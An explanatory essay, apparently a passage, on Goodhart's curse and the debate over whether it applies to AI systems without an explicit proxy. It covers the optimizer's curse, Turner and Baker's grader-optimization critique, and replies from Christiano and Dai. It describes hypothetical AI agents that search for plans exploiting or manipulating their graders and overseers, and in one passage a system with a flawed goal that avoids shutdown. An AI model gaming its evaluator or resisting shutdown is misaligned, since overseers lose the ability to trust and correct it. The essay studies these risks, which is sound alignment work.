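# Does Goodhart's curse apply to AI systems that do not maximize an explicit proxy?

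## What is Goodhart's curse?

Goodhart's curse is a selection effect in which anyone who chooses among many options using an imperfect measure of what they want tends to choose options that the measure overrates. The effect tends to grow as they consider more options. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, coined the term in *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their makers intend). The name combines the optimizer's curse, from decision analysis, and Goodhart's law, from economics. Yudkowsky presents the combination of these two effects as one of the central reasons to expect that small mistakes in a powerful AI system's goals would have large consequences.

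The argument uses four terms. V is the true values, meaning what the people who built a system wanted. U is the proxy, the measure the system actually uses to choose. An evaluator is any part of a system, hand-written or learned, that rates options. Argmax is the rule of choosing the highest-rated available option.

### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

The oldest version of the idea comes from auctions. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988) sets out their explanation in *The Winner's Curse*. Suppose a tract is worth the same to every company, and each company's experts estimate that worth. The estimates are right on average, but some are far too high and some far too low. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more,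 so the winner is usually a company that overestimated the tract's worth, and the overestimate tends to be larger when there are more bidders. As Thaler and Imas (2025) put it in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, the auctions a company wins are not a random sample of the auctions it enters.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Thaler describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions among MBA students, selling jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students underestimated the value, guessing $5.13 on average, but the average winning bid was still $10.01. Thaler also points out that a winner may either lose money by paying more than the prize is worth or make a smaller profit than expected.

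Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a single decision-maker faces the same problem as the winner of an auction, even without rival bidders. For example, a manager might estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the estimate for the chosen project will be too high on average, because a project is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated.

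The proof is short. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a version that needs one line of algebra. Let U be the estimate and V the true value, let a be the option with the highest estimate, and let b be the option that is truly best. Then:

U(a) − V(a) ≥ U(a) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b)

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the right-hand one because no option has a higher estimate than a. Since the estimates are unbiased, U(b) − V(b) averages zero. The disappointment, U(a) − V(a), therefore averages zero or more, whatever the shape of the errors.

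In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, which Ben-Haim reproduces, all the options are truly worth the same and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The average disappointment is then 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. It keeps growing slowly after that, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for thirty options.

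The disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, and it shrinks when one is clearly ahead. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options. When their true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. When they lie three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so the curse fades more slowly than it reported.) The curse is also weaker when the estimates share errors, because an error that inflates every estimate equally, such as one from a mistaken oil price, gives no option an advantage.

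### Ten options, and two results

Yudkowsky's example in the Arbital article uses estimates with errors of different sizes, unlike the estimates discussed so far. Five options are truly worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are truly worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are unbiased. Yudkowsky says the chooser is likely to pick a bad option but doesn't give the probability, which is easy to calculate.

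The highest estimate among the good options will usually be about $12. To beat it, a bad option needs an upward error of about $32, roughly a third of its standard deviation, and each bad option has about a 37% chance of that. The chance that all five bad options fall short is 0.63 to the fifth power, or about 10%. Argmax therefore picks a bad option about 90% of the time, and the average true value of its choice is about −$17. A random pick would average −$5, so argmax does worse than chance even though the estimates are unbiased.

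Two different results are at work in this example, and discussions of the curse often run them together. One is that the chosen option is worth less than it seemed. The other is that the chosen option is bad. They come apart if we keep the same ten true values and the same rule, and change only the size of the errors:

| Error on the $10 options (SD) | Error on the −$20 options (SD) | Bad option chosen | Average estimate of the choice | Average true value of the choice |
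|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2 | almost never | $12 | $10 |
| $100 | $100 | 37% | $151 | −$1 |
| $2 | $100 | 90% | $99 | −$17 |
| $100 | $2 | 1% | $126 | $10 |

When the large errors are on the bad options, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by about $116. When they are on the good options, the shortfall is almost the same, about $117, but the chooser now gets a good option 99 times in 100. Even when every option has large errors, which produces the greatest shortfall, argmax still beats a random pick. Selecting on noisy estimates is therefore enough to produce disappointment, but doing worse than chance also requires the largest errors to be on options that are in fact poor. Much of the argument about AI is about whether that pattern is likely.

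Smith and Winkler propose a partial remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains for lay readers. They treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with prior expectations using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs on new evidence. Suppose the chooser knows how noisy each of the ten estimates is and expects the values of such options to be normally distributed with an average of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15, which match the figures for these ten. An estimate of $100 on a noisy option then shrinks to about −$3, while an estimate of $12 on a precise one stays near $11.70. A noisy option would need an estimate of about $750 to be chosen.

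Yudkowsky objects that this correction depends on the prior and the error sizes being right. If the chooser wrongly believes that all ten estimates are equally precise, the correction shrinks them all in the same proportion. The ranking doesn't change, so the bad options are chosen as often as before. He argues that a wide enough search will also find flaws in the correction.

### Goodhart's law and the combination

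The economist Charles Goodhart formulated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. It originally held that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. The best-known version is looser: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that wider use has stretched the term, perhaps to the point of ambiguity. The Arbital article gives a typical example, in which IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code. This weakened whatever connection there had been between lines of code and useful work.

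Unlike the optimizer's curse, Goodhart's law is about a measure that works tolerably well until people begin to act on it. In Smith and Winkler's account of the optimizer's curse, a manager picks from a fixed list, and the estimates already contain errors before the manager starts choosing.

Yudkowsky puts the two together as follows. People have values V and try to convey them to a powerful AI system, which ends up with a proxy U. Perhaps U is a fair guide to V across the situations anyone has checked. A search for very high U will find places where V is high, but it will also find places where U is mistaken in the upward direction, and among the very highest scores the mistakes are unusually common. In his words, an agent that optimizes U "will implicitly seek out upward divergences of U from V." The agent needs no wish to defeat V. He expects the problem to grow with the system's power,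 since a more capable system searches more possibilities and can exploit smaller flaws. He also expects the upward errors to cluster where the system learned human values badly, which comes close to the damaging pattern in the ten-option example. (He extends the argument to systems that never list their options at all, such as those that improve a score by small steps.)

Yudkowsky's example is a system trained to produce smiles as a proxy for happiness. The two ordinarily go together, but the way to get the most smiles is to fill space with microscopic smiling faces, where nobody is happy. That outcome is the best by U (smiles) but worthless by V (happiness). Yudkowsky observes that the failure runs in only one direction. A system that truly maximized human happiness would still score fairly well by U, because it would produce more smiles than usual, though only a minute fraction of the number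 possible.

Yudkowsky does not claim that every imperfect proxy fails like this. He concedes in the Arbital article that the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way," and he gives a counterexample that he credits to Scott Garrabrant. In it, the proxy U and the true value V are jointly normal and positively correlated. Suppose V has mean zero and U is V plus independent noise of the same spread. An option with a score of 6 is then worth 3 on average, and an option with a score of 4 is worth 2. High scores overstate value on average, but choosing the highest score is still the best policy however many options there are, and harder selection increases the expected value.

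Because the word "Goodhart" covers both kinds of case, Garrabrant proposed a division into four types, which Manheim and Garrabrant later refined:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can properly measure.
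- Causal: somebody acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as a teacher does who raises test scores by altering the marks.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals takes advantage of the proxy, as in the (possibly legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones.

The correlated-normal example is purely regressional. Manheim and Garrabrant call this type unavoidable because any inexact measure diverges from the goal at the extremes, but by itself it only makes results fall short of expectations. The curse is alarming because of extremal failures, such as the microscopic smiles.

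Critics of the argument, chiefly Alex Turner and others who work on shard theory (an account of how training gives rise to values), say it assumes an agent that searches for whatever a fixed evaluator scores highest. They hold that an agent with learned values need not choose that way. Defenders, including Rohin Shah, Steven Byrnes and Wei Dai, reply that strong selection by any slightly wrong standard leads to the same result, whether or not the system contains an explicit score.

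## Does the original argument assume an agent that maximizes a fixed score?

Not strictly, although Yudkowsky often writes as if it did. He describes the AI system as having a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and he pictures it looking for outcomes with very large numbers. Most of his reasoning would survive without that picture. He doesn't set the argument out step by step, but it comes down to five premises:

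1. A system chooses among options according to some evaluation, U.
2. U differs from V, the values its makers had in mind.
3. The system has a wide range of options.
4. Its choice strongly favours options with high U.
5. Where U is high, the errors in U are large enough to outweigh real differences in V.

When all five hold, the system tends to choose options that score well but are poor. When only the first four hold, we can expect the chosen option to be worth less than its score, but it may still be the best one available.

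| Premise | Does Yudkowsky state it? | Does it need argmax? | Does it need a fixed U? | Does it need an explicit U? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. U decides the choice | Yes, with U as a utility function | No | No | No, but we must be able to say in advance what U is |
| 2. U differs from V | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3. The range is wide | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4. The choice strongly favours high U | Yes | No, argmax is the extreme case | Only while the system compares options | No |
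| 5. Errors outweigh differences in V | Partly: he expects it, but says the exact conditions are unknown | No | No | No |

### What Yudkowsky says about search and scores

Critics have good textual grounds for reading the argument as being about maximizers. In the Arbital article, people try to teach an AI system their values and end up "giving the AI a utility function U". Yudkowsky then compares the system to a genie that is "neutrally seeking out very large values of U". A companion piece, Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, relies on maximization even more, because the trouble in its example comes from maximizing a score that is harmless enough in itself. The utility function has only two values, 1 for any satisfactory outcome and 0 for the rest. Although nothing scores above 1, a system that maximizes expected utility could still take extreme measures to raise the probability of a satisfactory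 outcome from, say, 99% to 99.9%.

But Yudkowsky also applies the curse to gradient ascent, so he doesn't think it needs argmax. Gradient ascent repeatedly makes whatever small change raises a score fastest. It never lists the options and may never find the best one. Yudkowsky says it still selects over a large space, and that if the score is a flawed estimate, the method is "implicitly following and amplifying any upward errors in the estimator".

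The search in this passage is implicit, but gradient ascent still needs a score to climb, and the example has one. The example therefore supports the claim that Goodhart's curse can affect a system that doesn't compare a list of plans, but not the claim that it can affect a system without an evaluator.

Yudkowsky doesn't require U to be fixed either. In his fuller account, U is the system's current estimate of a formal target, and it improves as the system learns. The argument only requires U to stay the same while the system is choosing between options.

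It is harder to settle whether U must be explicit. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky argues that incoherent choices waste resources. The standard example is an agent that pays to swap A for B and then pays to swap back. He expects strong, general optimization to remove any waste that people could easily predict. The resulting agent would appear to have a utility function, whether or not it stored one.

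That would supply a U for the first premise, but it comes at a price. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that coherent preferences guarantee only that an agent maximizes some utility function, and put no restriction on which. If we work out U afterwards from whatever the system did, the system favours high U by definition and the argument predicts nothing. For the argument to have content, we need to identify U beforehand. It might be a score stored in the system, or a tendency that we observe in ordinary conditions and expect to continue in unusual ones. (Neth's own model treats AI systems as utility maximizers, and he notes that this is controversial.)

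### Strong selection without argmax

The fourth premise is a matter of degree. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) treats it that way formally, defining an optimizer as any process that takes a score, starting probabilities over states, and an amount of optimizing power, and produces new probabilities. With no power, the probabilities stay the same. More power never lowers the expected score, and as power grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states with scores near the top.

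Argmax fits this definition, and so does a gentler rule called the Boltzmann optimizer. If p(x) is the starting probability of state x and k is the optimizing power, the new probability is

P(x) = p(x)·e^(k·U(x)) / Σ p(y)·e^(k·U(y))

where the sum runs over all the states y. Every state keeps some chance at every finite k.

They illustrate the danger with a railway junction where a system sets two switches for two trains. The people in charge value the four settings at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns), and 0 (both turn and crash). The system's U agrees on the first three, but gives the crash a score of 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the Boltzmann formula gives these results:

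| Optimizing power (k) | Chance of a crash | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The system never applies argmax, yet by k = 10 it has lost about half the value that a random setting would have given. The loss here occurs because U gives the worst possible state the highest score.

Cross and colleagues prove that when the number of states is finite, and people regard none of them as perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists as soon as training allows U to be wrong about even one state. In their model of a continuous world, such proxies exist however small the permitted rate of error. These results show that catastrophic proxies are possible, but not that training would tend to produce one rather than one of the many other equally accurate proxies. Cross and colleagues also define catastrophe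 in the limit of unlimited power, where every optimizer ends up with the highest scores.

### When are the errors large enough?

I think the remaining premise, the fifth, is the weakest part of the original argument. Yudkowsky himself lists conditions that would make it safe to choose from a large space, such as very precise estimates or a clear lead for the best options, and the premise fails if any of them holds. He expects the premise to hold for powerful AI systems, but he offers no general proof.

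Yudkowsky's own two examples show why a proof is hard to find. In the correlated-normal case, the first four premises can all hold and harder selection still brings more V, while in the smile case harder selection ends with no V. His tentative explanation is that U has many local peaks. V is highest at a peak far below U's highest one, and V is low at U's highest peak.

If that explanation is right, the outcome depends heavily on where the search starts. A system that raised its score in small steps from ordinary human life might stop at a local maximum where people are happy. To reach the microscopic faces, it would have to pass through states with fewer smiles or start somewhere else. Gradient ascent can amplify errors along its path, but this particular disaster also requires a search that ranges widely.

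Scott Garrabrant, who supplied the normal example, also showed that a small change can make it fail. In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, he keeps the two correlated normal variables but allows only points within a fixed distance of the centre. Choosing the point with the highest U from a modest sample still finds high V. With an enormous sample, the chosen point lies near the spot on the edge of the disk where U is largest and V is only average.

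He gives a simpler example with whole numbers. U is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,000, and V equals U except when U is 1,000, where V is 0. The average V of a random draw is about 499. Choosing the draw with the highest U out of 30 raises the average to about 939. With 1,000 draws it falls to about 368, and with 10,000 it is almost zero, because a large enough sample will almost certainly include 1,000, the only value of U where V differs.

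*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay that quotes Yudkowsky's admission about the missing conditions, gives a fuller answer for errors that are independent of V. It takes U to be V plus such an error and examines what happens to V among options with very high U. The result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. In a normal distribution this happens very quickly, and fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. If V and the error are both normally distributed, an option with very high U most likely has a fairly high V and a fairly large error, so V keeps rising as selection for U gets stronger.

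When the distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much less rare, a very high U usually comes almost entirely from V or almost entirely from the error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, nearly all the highest scores come from error. A little selection then raises the average V, but very strong selection returns it to what a random pick would have given. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sorts such results into a benign regime, where optimization stays useful, a weak regime, where it becomes useless, and a strong regime, where it lowers the expected value.

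Selection can't do worse than chance if the errors are independent of V. It can when the errors depend on the kind of option, as in Yudkowsky's ten options, where the bad ones had the noisiest estimates. The heavy-tails essay gives some reason to expect such dependence in practice, because complicated plans tend to have larger effects and are also harder to evaluate. But it adds that some very good plans are easy to evaluate, such as formal proofs that a computer can check.

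The direction of the error matters as well as its size. Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with a nail factory in *All I know is Goodhart*. The proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal, and what people want is nails. Suppose the factory makes 100 pieces, 90 of them nails, and a powerful optimizer raises this to 1,000 pieces and no nails. The number of nails has fallen from 90 to 0. But someone else's values could differ from the proxy by the same amount in the opposite direction, so that they want twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. By that measure, the factory's output has risen from 110 to 2,000. Armstrong grants that this is an odd thing to want. His point is that we expect the proxy to fail because we already know something about what people want from a factory. *The reverse Goodhart problem* concludes more generally that maximizing a proxy isn't harmful under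 every utility function.

Human values cover many features of the world, which compete for limited resources. Neth builds on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a proxy measures only some of these features. If increasing any feature requires resources, a system that reaches the highest possible proxy score U will drive every unmeasured feature to its lowest possible level. Suppose happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter equally, so that V = x + y, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at its minimum of 0. V falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both features started at 3, but rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, if both started at 2.

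So even full maximization of an incomplete proxy can leave people better off than they were. Neth argues that it makes them worse off when the world already contains a good amount of something the proxy leaves out, and no gain in the measured features could make up for losing it. That seems plausible to me for a narrow proxy and a world as varied as ours. The argument is less useful for systems that aren't maximizers, because the theorem assumes the system reaches the highest U. The system can get there by any route, but the theorem doesn't establish how far along that route the harm begins.

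### Four meanings of "does not maximize an explicit proxy"

People who say that a system doesn't maximize an explicit proxy can mean quite different things, and some of them leave Yudkowsky's argument untouched.

They may mean only that nobody wrote the proxy down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the AI system to get high scores from that model. This evaluator is learned, but that is consistent with all five premises, since Yudkowsky's U also comes from a learning process.

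They may mean that the system has an evaluator but searches only a little. This weakens premises 3 (a wide range of options) and 4 (a strong preference for high scores), but may not remove either. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) says in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that he was mainly criticizing argmax over every possible plan. Wei Dai asked him whether an agent that rules out many plans isn't still applying argmax to the rest. Turner replied that he usually considers three plans at most, and that most of the effort goes into deciding what to think about. The optimizer's curse appears even with three options, but the overestimate it produces there is rarely catastrophic.

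*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some formal support for limiting AI systems. In its model, a sufficiently capable system with an imperfect proxy causes catastrophe, but a suitable proxy can improve on present results if the system's capabilities are constrained enough. Yudkowsky himself lists mild optimization, which means deliberately limiting optimization pressure, as a possible defence against the curse.

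Shard theorists usually make a stronger claim, that the agent has learned values which steer its thinking and does not aim for a high rating from those values. This denies the fourth premise, because nothing in the agent pushes it towards options that its own values overrate. Turner adds that an agent able to think about its own thinking would try to avoid such options. In its strongest form, the claim also denies the first premise, since a collection of influences on decisions need not combine into a single rating of all the options. Turner objects to describing this kind of thinking as argmax over a shorter list, and much of the dispute is about whether he is justified in distinguishing the two.

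Finally, the system may not compare options at all, in which case the first premise is false. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes processes that try out many candidates and keep the best from those that act and correct themselves. A thermostat belongs to the second group, and so does a plant, which achieves complicated things with no apparent target written inside it. But Demski notes that people often find effective controllers by searching for them, and the curse can then apply to that search, with whatever score the designers used as the proxy.

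## Why do critics say the curse belongs to agents that aim at a grade?

Critics argue that an agent that wants a high grade has a motive to look for mistakes in the grading, while an agent that wants what the grade is meant to measure does not. Turner made this case with Garrett Baker in 2022. He objects to designs that make the optimizer's curse as strong as possible, but he doesn't claim that anyone can escape it altogether. For example, he may wrongly reject the best of three research directions because he was grumpy when he considered it, but he doesn't expect that mistake to kill him.

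### What counts as grader-optimization

Turner and Baker criticize a design with two parts, a proposer (which they call the actor) and a grader. Suppose developers want an AI system to make diamonds. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce, and they train the proposer to find the plans with the highest possible ratings. If the training works, the proposer aims for high ratings. It will make diamonds as long as that is the best way to get high ratings. But a plan that makes the grader wrongly return an enormous number would be rated even higher, so a capable proposer will look for one.

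Turner calls this motivation grader-optimization. In December 2022 he clarified that an agent is a grader-optimizer only if the grader's output is the main or only thing it optimizes. Merely containing a grader isn't enough. For example, if he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he has used a rating while planning, but he isn't a grader-optimizer. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun.

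The term doesn't cover grading during training either. Giving a system a reward of +1 whenever it touches a diamond changes how it makes decisions, and the resulting system may or may not aim for rewards.

Grader-optimization also doesn't require tampering with a physical grader. One commenter, apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, thought the first essay conflated a grader out in the world, which an agent could manipulate through its actions, with a grader inside the agent's head. Turner replied that none of his arguments needed a physical grader. For example, the rule could be to give each plan the rating that Albert Einstein would have given it after some thought. Einstein is dead, so an agent can't tamper with him, but a proposer can still search for plans that he would have overrated.

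The same commenter doubted that the risk of fooling an internal grader depended much on how open-ended the task was. Turner disagreed, because more can happen in an open-ended setting. He thinks a position in the video game Dota 2 that manipulates the person judging it would be far harder to construct than a real situation that exploits that person's insecurities.

Turner has admitted that he remained somewhat confused about where to draw the line, so he relied on examples. Under one definition he tried, a grader-optimizer bases its decisions mainly on the output of some evaluating part and aims to make that output as high as possible. He adds that the evaluating part need not be explicit. A system with no written or stored score could still be a grader-optimizer. The definition is also hard to apply from the outside, because the man with five plans for his brother picks the highest-rated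 plan too. The difference lies in what each would do with more time. The man might think of other things his brother enjoys, whereas a grader-optimizer would study what makes a plan sound fun.

If Turner is right, several well-known proposals are vulnerable to Goodhart's curse. One is the approval-directed agent, which takes whatever action its overseer would rate most highly. Turner expects the curse to cause little trouble when the agent chooses among a few simple actions. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find paragraphs that exploit the overseer. He also rejects schemes in which an AI system aims at the verdict of an idealized judge, however wise that judge is.

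### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner and Baker illustrate the difference with a parable. Suppose a boy has been goofing off at school, and his mother, who wants him to take his education seriously, can choose exactly what he will care about. She could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and he would become "evaluation-child". Or she could make him care about working hard and behaving well, and he would become "value-child".

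At first the two boys behave alike. Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother that predicts a plan's consequences and rates the plan by adding a score for hard work to a score for good behaviour. He follows the highest-rated plan he can come up with. Value-child drops a plan when he sees that it involves slacking. Both boys start to learn, and their mothers relax.

Then the boys get a little smarter. The mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and without noticing it she thinks slightly better of any plan that puts her son near him. Evaluation-child's model of her includes this flaw, so he works a little less and spends a little more time around the gym, while value-child keeps working as before.

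When they are much smarter, evaluation-child begins to study his model of his mother's judgment, writing out how it works step by step and looking for weaknesses. Perhaps he discovers that if he draws a certain string of scribbles on a spare blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns 10 million, where an ordinary good plan gets 8 or 9. By the time he is superintelligent, he can recite an argument so persuasive that the model returns the largest number it can represent, and his behaviour no longer has anything to do with school.

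Value-child, meanwhile, has become very capable and still works hard. He cares about hard work and wants to keep caring about it, so he takes steps to keep his values from drifting. He sometimes slips, for instance by eating too much candy and coming to like it more than he meant to. Turner and Baker claim only that he has no reason to hunt for scribbles on a blackboard. They concede that a superintelligent value-child may still do something terrible, since his values may not be quite what his mother had in mind.

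Wei Dai asked how one would make a child care about hard work. Turner answered that such people exist, so such minds are possible, which is all the parable requires. He also suggested praise, M&Ms and films with hard-working heroes. His first answer is fair for a thought experiment about two motivations, but it leaves open whether developers could reliably produce value-child rather than a mind that only comes close.

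Value-child can also fool himself by accident. A commenter called tailcalled imagined him reading some popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would make him less distractible, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that value-child could do this and that he would be overrating the plan, but insisted that value-child isn't seeking such errors on purpose. How much safer that makes value-child depends on how many plans he considers and how common the disastrous ones are.

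### Why Turner and Baker blame the design

Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle for AI design is that people shouldn't build a computation that is trying to hurt them. Even if the computation never succeeds, running it wastes computing power. He compares this to adding a tiny refrigerator to a toaster to cool the toast while the heating element warms it.

Turner and Baker think grader-optimization breaks this rule by design. The proposer tries to fool a grader that is trying not to be fooled, and the developers hope the grader wins. They see a similar conflict within a single agent that applies argmax to every possible plan. Such an agent has to consider the plans most likely to mislead it without rating any of them unusually high.

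Dai pointed out that people often evaluate proposals from others who want to exploit them. Effective altruist funders, for example, consider many proposals, some from people trying to game the process. Nobody concludes that grant-making is doomed, and funders try to make their evaluations harder to game. Turner replied that funders have no choice, because the world already contains people who are after status and power, but that someone designing a charitable system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with people who aim to impress the funders. His reply is a reason not to deliberately build an AI that aims to impress its evaluator, but it wouldn't help developers whose training produced one by accident.

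Turner and Baker also think a superintelligent proposer that searches real-world plans would defeat a grader even for simple goals, such as making diamonds, petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry or playing tic-tac-toe. We might expect a grader for human values to be much harder to build, because human values are complicated. But even when the goal is as clear as picking five flowers, the system is aiming at somebody's judgment that it has picked them, and there are ways to corrupt that judgment that don't involve flowers. Since the difficulty stays the same as the goal gets simpler, they conclude that it comes from the system's design.

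The size of the search space supports the critics. If an agent can take any of ten actions at each of twenty steps, it has 10²⁰ plans to choose from. A grader that badly overrates only one plan in a billion would still badly overrate 100 billion of them. A proposer that understands the grader can search for one of these plans deliberately instead of relying on luck.

The easy goals on the list show that the complexity of human values isn't the whole problem, but the grader may not be the whole problem either. As Turner and Baker imagine them, all the goals require an AI system to change the physical world, and every grader has to recognize whether the change has happened. The difficulty might lie in specifying "diamond" or "flower" well enough for a superintelligent agent. If so, developers who tried to teach an agent to value diamonds directly would face some of the same difficulty.

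Rohin Shah also disputes that every imperfect grader fails. He says a grader only needs to be robust enough that the agent can't exploit the errors it would make. Turner's personal estimate is about 95% that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a proposer of similar intelligence, and about 90% that nobody will even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the proposer. His main reason is that the usual rule that checking a plan is easier than inventing one fails when the proposer knows how the grader works and designs the plan to get past it.

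Turner and Baker are just as doubtful about other ways of improving the grader. Forbidding suspicious plans makes the list of them part of the grader, so the list must be right about every plan the agent can propose. One commenter suggested using many graders with different training and favouring plans they agree on, though he suspected that a superintelligence could still exploit the group. Turner replied that the proposer would still be trying to trick each grader.

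In one example, Turner and Baker imagine a panel of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years assessing a plan, and they worry that some plan could impair the whole panel and make it return a huge number. Dai proposed a more cautious judge. He said he would spend the first 4,999 years slowly upgrading himself and his AI helpers, and would refuse to look at the plan if he still wasn't sure he could assess it safely. Turner answered that anything short of a perfectly robust procedure would get hacked. That seems too strong, because refusing to read dangerous plans removes one of the main ways to hack a judge, though the judge must still be able to tell when to refuse.

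Even a learned value can become a flawed grader if a system misuses it. Turner and Baker imagine an agent with a diamond shard, a learned influence that responds more strongly when a plan leads to more diamonds. If the agent searched every plan for the one that produced the strongest response, it would probably find an object that activated its concept of a diamond more strongly than a real diamond does. They therefore object to a search that maximizes the strength of a value's response, without claiming that learned values are flawless.

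### Rewarding one exact plan

Turner's claim that argmax over plans always goes wrong has a counterexample. A grader could give a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one specific way, and 0 to every other plan. An agent that maximized this score would sit down and chew gum. Turner accepted the point and said that Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had raised something similar months before.

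He then made the narrower claim that nobody knows how to design an argmax agent that operates in the real world and chooses a plan that does what its designers wanted, if they couldn't have specified the plan themselves. The gum-chewing rubric is safe because its writers already know the answer, so the grader makes no judgment that the proposer could exploit.

This version is more defensible, but it describes what people currently know how to do and no longer shows that argmax must fail. Some cases also fall between a chewing-gum plan and an open-ended one. For example, a computer can check a formal proof that no human could have written. If the system can only submit proofs, searching for one that passes may be useful and fairly safe. Turner could reply that such a system isn't choosing among plans in the real world. The open question would then be how much useful work people can turn into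 tasks with a reliable check.

### Planning as a useful ingredient

Christiano, if the comment is his, doesn't think people can avoid the problem by declining to build systems that search for high-scoring plans. Developers might build powerful AI systems that use a utility function to choose plans, for example by generating several and taking the best. Systems may also learn to plan this way without anyone intending it. He sees reasons to expect such systems to disempower humanity, but he knows of no safe algorithm that could replace planning. He thinks the closest thing to a workable answer is to run much the same planning algorithm with a utility function that doesn't reward taking power from people.

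Turner replied that he does not object to planning as such. Value-child plans, and he may compare plans before he acts. Turner wants to avoid a proposer that aims at the grade, because that design requires a grader that can withstand an enormous search. He acknowledged that a value-child with bad values "will kill you" and that he had no general recipe for getting the benefits of search without the risks.

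Turner and Christiano are partly addressing different questions. Turner describes a motivation that developers shouldn't aim for, while Christiano asks what they should build instead. Turner's answer to Christiano depends on whether an agent like value-child can plan as well as a system that searches for high scores. It also depends on how the agent's mind would work, which the parable doesn't explain.

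### Would argmax agents win?

Dai raised a related worry about competition. Suppose two developers build AI systems that start with equal abilities and resources, but only one system uses argmax or tries to approximate it. Dai expects that system to win, so he would prefer a form of alignment that doesn't require giving up argmax.

Turner thinks this is backwards. An agent that uses argmax over every plan must spend effort searching for plans that exploit its own evaluations, and then more effort defending against them. It would even have to consider what Turner calls basilisks, ideas so well designed to manipulate the thinker that considering them is dangerous. A sensible agent would choose what to think about next and avoid plans and ideas like these.

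Charles Foster, in a comment that Turner recommended to Dai, says the flaw in an argmax agent is that it evaluates the consequences of carrying out a given plan but not the consequences of generating its plans in a given way. If it evaluated both, it would predict that searching every plan would lead it to one that fools its own grader, and it would choose another method.

Another reader asked why the extra effort wouldn't be worthwhile, since a wider search also finds more good plans. Turner's answer was more modest than his reply to Dai. He said the extra effort is for whoever has to make the grader robust. Once a suitable grader exists, he expects evaluation-child and value-child to use about the same amount of computing, and he thinks value-child could search just as many sensible plans.

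Turner's reply to Dai works best when the agent's errors are in prediction. If an agent picks plans because it has overestimated their chances of success, many will fail, and a competitor with better judgment will beat it. But an agent with accurate predictions and the wrong goal is at much less of a disadvantage. A system that wants to fill space with tiny smiling faces could be very good at acquiring factories, and competing for resources would not correct its goal.

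Another commenter told Dai that useful AI systems wouldn't use argmax, because predictions about the distant future are so uncertain that choosing the highest estimate mostly selects noise. The commenter said better methods look more like softmax, the kind of rule that the Boltzmann formula describes. Dai asked which of the standard arguments this would change. If a system with a flawed goal rates staying on far above shutting down, softmax will keep it on almost every time. If the two options are equally likely at the start, the optimizing power is 1 and their scores differ by 10 points, the chance that the system stays on is over 99.99%.

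### Is AIXI at cross purposes with itself?

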